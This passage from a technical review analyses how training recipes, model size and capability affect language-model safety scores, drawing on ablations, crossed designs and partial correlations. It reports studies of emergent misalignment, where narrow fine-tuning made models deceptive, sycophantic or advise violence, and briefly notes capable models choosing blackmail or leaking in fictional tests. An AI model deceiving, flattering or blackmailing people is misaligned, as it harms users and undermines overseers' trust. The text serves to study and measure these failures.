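| Model | Harmful answers, BeaverTails |
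|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% |
| After verifiable rewards | 15.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 27.5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 50.3% |

These four models share a starting point, so this is the cleanest comparison in the study. It still favours verifiable rewards, but it doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the data. Other groups trained OpenThinker and s1.1 on their own examples, and the large gap between those two models suggests that the examples matter a great deal. A proper ablation would use the same mathematics problems for both methods and include a supervised model trained on answers written by the starting model.

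Cho and colleagues also explain mathematically why verifiable rewards might preserve safety. For a given prompt, let g be the chance that a line of response is correct and s the chance that it is safe. The best policy under their training objective multiplies the original probability of each response by w = exp(g/β) and rescales, where β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Average safety then changes by

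$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[s]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{old}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w]}$$

If safe responses are no more or less likely to be correct than unsafe ones, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. For a request to write malware, the mathematics checker rewards no response, so w is the same for every response. But this analysis treats each prompt separately. Training a real model on mathematics problems changes weights that it also uses to respond to harmful requests, which may be why the 32-billion-parameter model became less safe.

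### Narrow training with broad effects

Some training can damage many behaviours without greatly changing how often a model refuses. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it by training models on incorrect advice and other narrow data.

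According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the original experiment included a control in which the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. The context seems to have changed what the model learned from the code about how to behave.

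Domingues and colleagues measured the effect more broadly by fine-tuning eight open models on 13 narrow datasets. They tested eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and excluded prompts from the same domain as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no increase in misalignment. If r is the rate of a bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after, their measure is

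$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

Δ is the increase as a share of the largest possible increase. For example, a rise in deception from 60% to 77% gives a Δ of 0.425. The table shows results for five of the eight models, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | All behaviours, Δ | Deception, Δ | Sycophancy, Δ | Refusal rate, change in points | Capability, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | -6.3 | -6.7 |
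| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | -4.1 | -1.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.0 | +0.2 |

Gemma-3-12B became more deceptive and more sycophantic even though it refused slightly more often and lost no capability, so a general loss of refusals can't explain the change. For Ministral, the loss of capability may account for part of the change. The behaviours also didn't change in fixed proportion to one another. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual short test of emergent misalignment, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28. If there is a common cause, it affects some behaviours much more than others.

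One candidate for a common cause is a persona, a general pattern of character that the model can adopt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, that four unrelated domains of bad data had in common. These directions were present before fine-tuning. Removing that component from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no fine-tuning produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between behaviours, because the experiments both removed and added the proposed common cause itself.

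*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama-3.3-70B that comes closer to testing whether one safety property affects another. Fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on MASK, an honesty test, from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then used two methods to push the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty. The first raised the honesty score to 79.4% and lowered the rate of misaligned answers to 24.2%. With the second, the figures were 74.6% and 20.8%.

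This intervention targeted honesty without further training, and other behaviour improved too. That is some evidence that honesty affects other behaviour, but the direction may represent more than honesty. If it also contains part of a general good persona, the intervention again changed a common cause. About half of the misalignment remained, even though the model became more honest than it was before training on the bad data.

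These experiments suggest that a developer that carefully removes incorrect or malicious answers from its training data might improve several safety scores at once. A record of the refusal data used to train each released model would miss this effect. We don't know how much of the variation between released models it explains, because the experiments used datasets made up largely or entirely of bad answers, which few developers would knowingly use.

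### Reading an ablation

Chance can produce a difference between two training runs, so an ablation needs several random seeds for each version. Lambert and colleagues repeated their instruction tuning with five seeds on the 8B model, and the average over all their tests ranged only from 59.8 to 60.1. Three runs of the 70B model gave 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. If s is the standard deviation between runs, the standard error of a difference between two versions with n runs each is

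$$\mathrm{SE}=s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

For the 70B model, s is about 1.3, so the difference between one run of each version has a standard error of nearly 1.9 points. Removing the safety data lowered the 8B model's overall average by 2.1 points. A single pair of runs could not reliably detect a change of that size in the 70B model. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 15 runs of each version. Individual safety scores may vary more or less than the average, so researchers should report the variation for each one.

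Researchers should also choose which run to report in the same way for both versions. The 8B model's average in the safety ablation, 60.1, matches that of its best seed. If the version without safety data had only one run, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of the data. Here the exaggeration could be only a few tenths of a point, but for the 70B model it could be larger than the effect of the safety data.

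The effect of an ingredient can depend on what else is in the recipe. To test for an interaction between X and Y, a researcher needs four models:

$$I=s(X\text{ and }Y)-s(X\text{ only})-s(Y\text{ only})+s(\text{neither})$$

If the effects add up, I is zero. The WildJailbreak mixtures supply all four for direct and jailbreak-style prompts. The percentages of safe answers on HarmBench were 96.9 with both kinds of prompt, 98.1 with direct prompts only, 79.2 with jailbreak-style prompts only and 40.9 with neither, so I is -39.5. Direct prompts added 57.2 points to a mix without safety data but only 17.7 to one that already had the jailbreak-style prompts. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, because no score can exceed 100. Still, removing one ingredient from a recipe with many can make that ingredient look unimportant when another has the same effect.

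The content of training examples may also matter to a behaviour even when deleting them has little effect on it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied whether models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. For each of four small models, they selected the 2.5% of training examples that a statistical method rated most influential, then retrained from the same base with the data in the same order. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting the answers to decline the question made the models decline more often, and rewriting them the opposite way made the models decline less often.

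Sometimes a null result comes from the training method rather than the data. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed in the experiments on emergent misalignment, but Domingues and colleagues point out that their fine-tuning method (LoRA, which trains small additions to selected parts of a network) reached the attention components in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. The model may be resistant to bad data, or the training may not have been able to change it much.

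A fixed base model may already have had safety training. Maini and colleagues, for example, put refusals into pretraining by turning harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. Adding refusal data to such a base would probably have less effect than adding it to one that had never seen a refusal. More generally, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on particular prompts before narrow fine-tuning predicted its alignment scores on those prompts afterward. An ablation therefore estimates an ingredient's effect on one starting model, and researchers should repeat it on others before generalizing the result.

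Results from small models may not hold for frontier models. Li and colleagues expected their results to hold for larger models but tested none above 7 billion parameters, and Bianchi and colleagues did not establish whether larger models need more safety examples. The experiments on emergent misalignment included models of up to 70 billion parameters and showed no clear relation between size and susceptibility. Frontier developers also use many more training stages, any of which could strengthen or reverse the effect of an earlier one. An ablation on a small model can identify scores that an ingredient might cause to correlate in frontier models, but measuring that effect requires training at or near frontier scale.

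## Separating recipe from model size

Changing one ingredient on a fixed base model shows what the ingredient does to that model only. To learn whether a larger model would respond in the same way, an experimenter can use a crossed design, which applies each of several recipes to each of several base models. The score of recipe i on base model j is then

$$y_{ij}=m+r_i+b_j+(rb)_{ij}+e_{ij}$$

Here m is the overall average, r_i is the recipe effect, b_j is the base-model effect and e_ij is chance variation. The interaction, (rb)_ij, is the difference between a recipe's effect on one base model and its average effect. If the interactions are all zero, switching recipes changes every base model's score by the same number of points.

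Tables of released models rarely allow this calculation, because they lack many of the combinations of recipe and size.

### Olmo 3 at two sizes

Ettinger and colleagues post-trained base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters with both the Instruct and the Think recipe, which gives a small crossed design from a single developer. The table shows three safety scores after instruction tuning. StrongREJECT consists of 2,294 harmful prompts, most of them disguised with one of 37 jailbreak techniques.

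| Score | Instruct 7B | Think 7B | Instruct 32B | Think 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 87.7 | 67.8 | 90.5 | 66.5 |
| StrongREJECT | 93.5 | 74.8 | 95.5 | 75.9 |
| BBQ accuracy | 74.3 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 90.6 |

On HarmBench, the Instruct model scores 19.9 points higher than the Think model at 7 billion parameters and 24.0 points higher at 32 billion. The recipe effect is the average of these two gaps, and the interaction is the difference between them. The size effect is the average gain from 7 to 32 billion parameters across the two recipes.

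| Score | Recipe effect (Instruct minus Think) | Size effect (32B minus 7B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | +22.0 | +0.8 | +4.1 |
| StrongREJECT | +19.2 | +1.6 | +0.9 |
| BBQ accuracy | -8.7 | +7.6 | +7.2 |

Across the four models, HarmBench and StrongREJECT have a correlation of 0.996. We can work out how much of this comes from each effect. Writing R, S and I for the recipe effect, size effect and interaction, the sum of products for two scores x and y in a two-by-two design is

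$$\sum(x-\bar x)(y-\bar y)=R_xR_y+S_xS_y+\tfrac{1}{4}I_xI_y$$

For HarmBench and StrongREJECT, the three terms are 420.3, 1.2 and 0.9 when calculated from the unrounded effects. The choice of recipe therefore accounts for more than 99% of the covariance, and model size for almost none.

WildGuard graded HarmBench and a separate classifier graded StrongREJECT, so a shared grader is not the explanation. The institute also did not tune its models to both tests, since it consulted HarmBench during development but kept StrongREJECT unseen until later.

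BBQ accuracy and HarmBench scores have a correlation of -0.67. Here the terms are -191.0 for the recipe, +5.7 for model size and +7.4 for their interaction, so the apparent trade-off between avoiding bias and refusing harmful requests comes entirely from the recipe. With the Instruct recipe, the larger model does better on both tests.

Part of the reason may be that reasoning, which the Think recipe trains, helps on BBQ. Across the four models, BBQ accuracy correlates at 0.93 with scores on MMLU, a knowledge test on which the larger models and the Think models do better. HarmBench correlates with MMLU at -0.50. Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised MMLU by 10 to 12 points under each recipe but changed HarmBench by less than 3. An analyst who had only the scores might miss this and conclude that capability makes models less safe.

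### How far to trust the four models

Each combination of recipe and size comes from one training run. The institute averaged three rounds of testing, which reduces chance variation in the models' answers but not variation between training runs. If the scores of repeated runs had a standard deviation of s, the recipe and size effects would each have a standard error of s, and the interaction a standard error of 2s. If s were 2 points, the recipe effect on HarmBench would be 11 standard errors from zero and the interaction only about one. The design therefore gives good evidence that the recipes differ on refusal, but very little evidence about whether the difference grows with size.

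The correlation of 0.996 is also less impressive than it looks. The models form two pairs, one for each recipe, and the scores within each pair are similar. Any two tests on which the same pair scores well above the other will have a correlation close to 1.

The two model sizes differ in recipe as well as in number of parameters, though none of the recipe differences is large. The 32-billion-parameter base model had slightly less initial pretraining than the smaller one (5.5 trillion tokens against 5.9 trillion) and twice as much training on long documents. The institute also filtered the Think data again before using it on the larger model, leaving about 86,000 safety examples instead of 90,000. The larger Instruct model belongs to version 3.1, which came out later than the other three models.

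The starting points matter more, because the Instruct models began from the instruction-tuned Think models. The gap between the recipes is therefore the effect of a second round of instruction tuning. At 7 billion parameters, this round used 3.4 billion tokens, compared with 45.4 billion for the Think round before it. This fairly short round raised HarmBench scores by about 20 points. We can't infer how safe an Instruct model trained directly from the base model would be. The institute tried skipping the Think round on a 7-billion-parameter development model, which lowered its average capability score by 3.3 points, but that comparison included no safety tests.

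### Thinking on and off

Because only the Think models reason before answering, the recipe effect could come partly from what a model does at the time of the test rather than from what it learned about safety. Some Qwen 3 models can answer either way, which makes it possible to change only this and leave the weights alone. Ettinger and colleagues ran two of them in both modes:

| Score | 8B, thinking off | 8B, thinking on | 32B, thinking off | 32B, thinking on |
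|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 74.2 | 74.0 | 77.3 | 67.3 |
| StrongREJECT | 83.5 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 79.3 |
| DoAnythingNow | 81.2 | 53.1 | 87.7 | 59.0 |
| BBQ accuracy | 87.6 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 89.7 |

Thinking lowered StrongREJECT by 8 to 10 points and raised BBQ accuracy by 2 to 4. These changes go in the same direction as the differences between Olmo's Instruct and Think models and are a quarter to half as large, so some of the apparent recipe effect in Olmo may come from thinking before answering. On HarmBench, thinking changed the larger Qwen model's score by 10 points and the smaller one's by almost nothing, so it isn't clear how much of Olmo's 22-point gap on that test comes from thinking.

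Latif and colleagues made the same comparison with four smaller Qwen3 models, using the harmful requests in AILuminate and SORRY-Bench. They counted how often the final answer gave harmful help. The last column uses only prompts the model answered in both modes.

| Qwen3 size | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +6.2 points |
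| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.2 points |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +3.2 points |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 points |

The increase at 8 billion parameters could be chance (p = 0.054). When the researchers also counted harmful content in the visible reasoning, the increases were larger (5.2 to 13.4 points) and clear at every size. A model can work out harmful details in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. Tests that remove the reasoning before grading, as Olmo's do, don't detect this.

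Size had a much larger effect here than in Olmo. With thinking off, the rate of unsafe answers fell by about 31 points between the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter models, but didn't fall further at 8 billion. Increasing size may help very small models a lot but make little difference once a model follows instructions well. The researchers ran the two larger models with weights compressed to 4 bits and the two smaller ones at higher precision, so the comparison between sizes is less reliable than the one between modes.

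### What preference training changed

The crossed design can be repeated after each training stage. The next table shows how many points each score changed during DPO.

| Score | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B | Think 7B | Think 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | +6.6 | +3.4 | +4.9 | +3.2 |
| StrongREJECT | -4.3 | -6.2 | +0.7 | +1.3 |
| Harmful WildJailbreak prompts refused | -8.4 | -32.0 | +4.1 | -0.1 |
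| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | +8.3 | +12.7 | -0.6 | +0.4 |

In both Instruct models, DPO raised HarmBench scores and lowered StrongREJECT scores, although the two had risen and fallen together across the four models. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model gained 6.6 points on HarmBench and lost 4.3 on StrongREJECT, where the regression line through the four models would have predicted a gain of 5.7. The correlation across the four models was still 0.98 after DPO because the gap between the recipes remained much larger than these changes. Looking only at the finished models would therefore not show that DPO had moved the two scores in opposite directions.

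The Instruct models refused fewer WildJailbreak prompts after DPO. The smaller model's refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 11.9% to 3.6%, but its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by about as much, so its balanced accuracy stayed at about 84.5. The larger model's balanced accuracy fell from 85.2 to 75.6 because, although it answered nearly every harmless prompt after DPO, it refused only about half of the harmful ones.

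The tests disagree partly because they reward different behavior. HarmBench gives credit for any harmless answer, while WildJailbreak gives credit on harmful prompts only for a refusal. A model that learns to redirect harmful requests towards something safe could therefore score higher on HarmBench and lower on WildJailbreak. But this can't be the whole explanation, because scores also fell on StrongREJECT, which measures how much harmful help an answer gives.

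DPO barely affected the Think models' handling of jailbreaks. The two branches differed in their preference data and in their learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. The rate for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model was more than twelve times the rate for the Think model of the same size. The contrast between the branches may therefore reflect the learning rates as well as the data.

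### When the same recipe runs for longer

The final Think models went through reinforcement learning on the same set of prompts, but for different lengths of time. Version 3.1 of the larger model continues the training run of version 3.0.

| | Think 7B | Think 32B, version 3.0 | Think 32B, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1,400 | 750 | 2,300 |
| HarmBench | 75.4 | 73.5 | 89.7 |
| StrongREJECT | 79.0 | 80.8 | 90.5 |
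| DoAnythingNow | 23.4 | 20.2 | 54.7 |
| Harmful WildJailbreak prompts refused | 39.0 | 25.6 | 71.7 |
| BBQ accuracy | 89.2 | 88.2 | 85.5 |

The apparent effect of size depends on which version of the larger model we use. On HarmBench, version 3.0 is 1.9 points worse than the smaller model, but version 3.1 is 14.3 points better. Version 3.0 is the fairer comparison because it was trained on a similar number of prompts to the smaller model. It processed twice as many prompts per step, so its 750 steps covered about 96,000 prompts, counting repeats, compared with about 90,000 for the smaller model. At the same batch size, version 3.1's 2,300 steps would cover about 294,000.

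Extra training raised four refusal scores by 10 to 46 points without any change in parameters or data. Capability scores changed less consistently. MMLU rose by only one point, a chat score fell by five, and the score on a test of following precise instructions rose by about 20.

It isn't clear why refusals increased so much, since this stage had no separate safety category. But some of its chat prompts came from the Tülu 3 instruction-tuning set, about 12% of which is safety data. If harmful requests remained among them, the model may have been rewarded for refusing, because a judge compared many chat answers with a reference answer, and the reference for those requests would probably have been a refusal. The institute had also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a small tendency to refuse could grow over a long run. Training two copies for 2,300 steps,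 one without any harmful chat prompts, would test this explanation.

### Twelve models of the same size

Latif and colleagues tested twelve versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, including the base model. Besides the Instruct and Think versions, they tested five RL-Zero models, which the institute made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model without any instruction tuning. These are the results for the two DPO versions and the RL-Zero models:

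| Olmo 3 7B version | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| RL-Zero, mixed | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| RL-Zero, general chat | 55.7% | 59.3% |

The two rates correlate at 0.98 across all twelve versions, which share their size and pretraining. Refusal data can't explain all of this correlation. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, and training for general chat made it much less safe, perhaps because the judge rewarded helpful answers. Training to follow precise instructions greatly reduced unsafe answers, but the model may not have learned to refuse, since an answer that meets every formatting rule but contains nothing useful also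 counts as safe.

The final Think model gave more unsafe answers than the final Instruct model, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The developer's own tests found a difference in the same direction, though the gap on HarmBench was larger, at 19.5 points.

The two sets of results conflict on DPO's effect on safety. Latif and colleagues found that it made both branches less safe. In the Think branch, unsafe answers rose from 8.9% to 12.2% on SORRY-Bench and from 13.8% to 18.2% on AILuminate. Ettinger and colleagues found that the same Think model became slightly safer after DPO, improving by 4.9 points on HarmBench, 4.1 on harmful WildJailbreak prompts and 0.7 on StrongREJECT.

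The grader probably isn't the main reason. Latif and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, but the Think model also fulfilled more harmful requests after DPO when scored with SORRY-Bench's own grader (46.3%, up from 34.9%). The prompts and sampling methods also differ. Latif and colleagues took each model's single most likely answer, while the institute sampled with some randomness and averaged three runs. Running both versions on all of the tests with one sampling method would show which difference matters. Until then, an analyst can't say how DPO affects safety, even for this one model.

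Outside the Olmo family, Latif and colleagues found similar contrasts among models of equal size. On AILuminate, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 10.8% of prompts, compared with 55.2% and 54.5% for two reasoning models of the same size, DeepSeek's and VibeThinker-1.5B. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model gave unsafe answers to 15.5%, slightly more than the smaller one. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the recipe from that of the developer, but size does not easily explain the differences.

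Another experiment tested whether VibeThinker-3B could be made safer without reducing its ability in mathematics. The method creates 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores the copies' answers and moves the model towards the changes that scored best. It also pulls the weights back towards their starting values. With only 30 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless, unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while accuracy on 200 mathematics problems went from 93.0% to 92.5%. Without the pull towards the starting weights, unsafe responses fell only to 13.8%, a drop that could be due to chance.

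Scores on both sets of harmful requests improved, by 3.6 points on AILuminate and 7.4 on SORRY-Bench. The original and retrained models are the same size and have nearly the same mathematics score, but including both in a table of finished models would add to the correlation between the two safety tests. However, the researchers ran each method only once, and the Claude model that supplied the training rewards also judged the results.

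### One data change on several base models

Olmo's two base models came from the same developer and had similar pretraining, so using base models from different families is a stronger test of whether a recipe effect is general. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) removed a fifth of the examples from the Tülu 3 instruction-tuning data to create SafeTulu, then trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on both the original and the reduced dataset.

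The researchers used gradients to choose which examples to remove. If an example's gradient points in nearly the same direction as that of an unsafe answer, training on the example should also make the unsafe answer more likely, even if the example looks harmless. They compared each of the 939,343 training examples with a set of unsafe answers and removed the 20% whose gradients matched most closely, or about 188,000.

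Full gradients for so many examples would take a great deal of compute, so the researchers used only the last four blocks of the network and compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. This cut the work to about an hour on eight GPUs.

Training on SafeTulu made GCG, an attack that adds an automatically optimised string of text to a harmful request, less successful in all three model families. This is better evidence of a general recipe effect than a large reduction in one family would have been. The models largely kept their capability or improved, and SafeTulu also did better than data filtered by a language model that looked for unsafe content. The attack's success rate fell by at most 22%, and predicting the effect on a fourth family requires knowing how much the reduction varied across these three.

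The removed examples included failed attempts to use tools, arithmetic word problems, and plain coding tasks. Two developers could use identical refusal data and still produce models that differ in safety because one included more of this ordinary-looking material.

The same paper suggests that a training example that weakens safety in one base model may do less damage in another. Reddy and colleagues took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matching examples of secure code, and tested whether gradients could connect the insecure ones to the harmful answers of models trained on insecure code. When they compared a random example of each kind, the insecure one was more similar to the harmful answers 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, where guessing would give 50%. The code was the same, so the difference came from the models and the harmful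 answers each had given. They also found that gradients from one model don't always match the harmful answers of another.

### Giving every model the same extra training

Most analysts can't rerun other developers' recipes, but they can train open models further. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) propose giving every model the same extra training on the kind of task in the test before comparing scores. Otherwise, one model may beat another only because its developer trained it more on similar tasks. The paper is about this legitimate kind of training, rather than training on leaked test questions.

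The remedy depends on diminishing returns. Suppose a model has already had an amount t of relevant training and we add the same amount T to every model. A simple equation for its score is

$$s=c-k\,e^{-(t+T)}$$

where c is the highest score the model could reach with unlimited practice and k is how far below that it would score with none. Take two models with c = 95 and k = 40, one with t = 2 and the other with t = 0. Before any extra training, they score 89.6 and 55.0. After we add T = 3 to both, they score 94.7 and 93.0, so the gap has fallen from 34.6 points to 1.7. If the models had different values of c, that difference would remain, and it would no longer be mixed up with practice.

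The WildJailbreak experiments support the assumption of diminishing returns for refusal, because adding direct prompts helped much less when the training data already included jailbreak-style prompts.

To apply the method to a correlation between two safety scores, an analyst could train a panel of open models on the same refusal data, including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and then measure refusal and resistance to planted instructions again. If the two scores had risen together because some developers used more refusal data, the correlation should shrink. If it stays about the same, differences in refusal training are unlikely to be the main cause, and capability and other practices become more likely explanations. Keeping an untouched copy of each model also lets the analyst check whether the models with the lowest initial refusal scores gained the most.

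This can fail in several ways. Extra training may push every model close to 100% on the refusal test, and the correlation would then shrink only because the test no longer distinguishes between models. A harder test or less training would avoid this. The same data can also affect base models differently, as the gradient experiments suggest, so equal training may create new differences while removing old ones. And a learning rate that suits a 7-billion-parameter model may be too high or too low for a larger one, so identical settings may not amount to equal training. An analyst can try two or three rates for each model and see whether the conclusion changes.

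Equal training estimates how models would compare if they had all had similar safety training, which helps to explain a correlation. But a company choosing a model needs to know how safe each one is as released, so the original scores are the relevant ones. The method also requires access to the weights, so it can't include most of the commercial models in a typical safety table.

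## Adjusting for capability

Analysts who can't give every model the same extra training, because they have only a table of scores, can still adjust for capability statistically. They can check whether two safety scores still rise together among equally capable models.

### The *Safetywashing* procedure

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues gave each model a single capability score and correlated it with the model's results on dozens of safety tests. They analysed 27 base models and 26 chat models separately, in four steps:

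1. Collect every model's scores on 12 capability tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, in a matrix B with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. Rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test doesn't count for more just because its scores are more spread out.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. A model's value on this combination is its capability score.
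4. Orient each safety test so that higher is safer, and compute Spearman's rank correlation between its scores and the capability scores.

If w_k is the weight of test k, the capability score of model i is

$$c_i=\sum_k w_k B_{ik},\qquad \text{with } w \text{ chosen to maximise } \operatorname{var}(c)\ \text{ subject to } \sum_k w_k^2=1$$

The first component accounted for 78.3% of the variance in capability results among base models and 70.8% among chat models. The table shows how some of the safety tests correlated with this component.

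| Safety test | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising right and wrong) | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with no clear answer | 0.31 | -0.37 |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | -0.32 | 0.29 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | -0.66 | -0.67 |
| HarmBench, direct requests | -0.66 | -0.18 |
| HarmBench, jailbreaks written by people | -0.79 | -0.31 |
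| WMDP (lacking dangerous knowledge) | -0.91 | -0.89 |

Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.40 low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another among chat models.

On both HarmBench tests, the negative correlation with capability is much stronger among base models than among chat models. A weak base model may "resist" a jailbreak only because it can't write a useful answer, which would explain why more capable base models score much worse. The correlation is probably weaker among chat models because refusal training varies a lot between developers.

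The smaller correlations are imprecise. Even if the 26 models were independent, a correlation of 0.30 would have a 95% confidence interval from about -0.1 to 0.6. They aren't, since eight of them are different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-1.5.

The correlation with capability also depends on how a test is scored, so choosing a score that excludes general ability leaves less to adjust for. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, because it also rewards correct answers. Calibration error, which does not, had a correlation of only 0.20. Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast on R-Judge, a test of whether models can identify unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents. MMLU had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy but only 0.16 with the share of harmless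 records that a model recognised.

### What later work has found

Newer tests have given mixed results. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. This suggests that the strong result for TruthfulQA, which largely rewards accuracy, doesn't extend to honesty. Wang and colleagues tested 21 models in fictional scenarios and found that more capable models tended to choose blackmail or leaking more often, with a correlation of -0.44 between capability and avoiding such actions.

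*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. But the rating measures capability imperfectly. In *Safetywashing*, ratings from the same site (then called Chatbot Arena) correlated at 0.62 with the capability score.

*LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, found instead that more capable models were generally safer. The trend was clearest among proprietary models, and the researchers suggest that safety tuning, better instruction following and better reasoning are likely reasons. If safety tuning does contribute, part of the apparent effect of capability comes from the training recipe.

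Small panels can also produce strong correlations with capability that weaken as more models are tested. Among the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, the correlation between MMLU and recognising harmless records was 0.85, but it fell to 0.16 when they tested more.

### Correlation at equal capability

Partial correlation estimates how much of the correlation between two safety scores remains once capability is held fixed. We predict each safety score from capability with a straight line, subtract the predictions, and correlate what is left (the residuals). The same result follows from three ordinary correlations:

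$$r_{xy\cdot c}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xc}^2)(1-r_{yc}^2)}}$$

Here x and y are the safety scores and c is the capability score. The product in the numerator is the correlation we would expect between x and y if capability were their only link. Suppose x and y correlate at 0.60 with each other, and at 0.80 and 0.50 with capability. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.40, and the partial correlation is 0.20/0.52, or about 0.38.

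Wang and colleagues ranked the models on each safety test and on capability, predicted the safety ranks from the capability ranks, and computed Spearman's correlation between the residuals. Their capability score was the average of standardised MMLU and GPQA results.

Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, with a test of resistance to jailbreaks. After they adjusted for capability, the correlation across 19 models was 0.72, so capability, at least as they measured it, doesn't explain why the two tests agree. This fits the Olmo 3 results, in which model size accounted for almost none of the covariance between two refusal tests. But AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests, so Wang and colleagues don't treat the agreement as evidence of general safety. The 0.72 estimate is also imprecise, with an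 interval from 0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled the developers.

A partial correlation near zero can be equally uncertain. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks. After adjusting for capability, there was no clear relation between task success and any of three safety scores. The largest partial correlation was 0.23 in absolute value, but the panel was too small to reliably detect correlations smaller than about 0.62.

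The method also assumes that capability has a straight-line effect, or a steadily rising one when it uses ranks. Unsafe answers from Qwen3 models fell steeply between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. If two safety scores both follow a curve like that, straight-line fits will be wrong at the same capability levels, so the residuals will correlate. Plotting the residuals against capability can reveal the problem.

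### When post-training changes the capability score

A chat model's capability score depends partly on its training recipe. In the *Safetywashing* results, Qwen-1.5 110B ranked second in capability among the base models, but its chat version ranked seventh among the chat models. DeepSeek 67B rose from eighth among the base models to fifth among the chat models.

Post-training doesn't change every capability test in the same direction either. Jin and colleagues compared base models with the average of their instruction-tuned versions, leaving out versions specialised for mathematics:

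| Test | Qwen2.5-14B, base | Qwen2.5-14B, tuned | Llama-3-8B, base | Llama-3-8B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 61% | 64% | 46% | 51% |
| MATH, hardest level | 29% | 55% | 5% | 11% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 40% | 32% | 33% | 30% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 53% | 49% | 33% | 35% |

An analyst would conclude that tuning had made Qwen2.5-14B much more capable if they measured capability with MATH, but less capable if they used GPQA.

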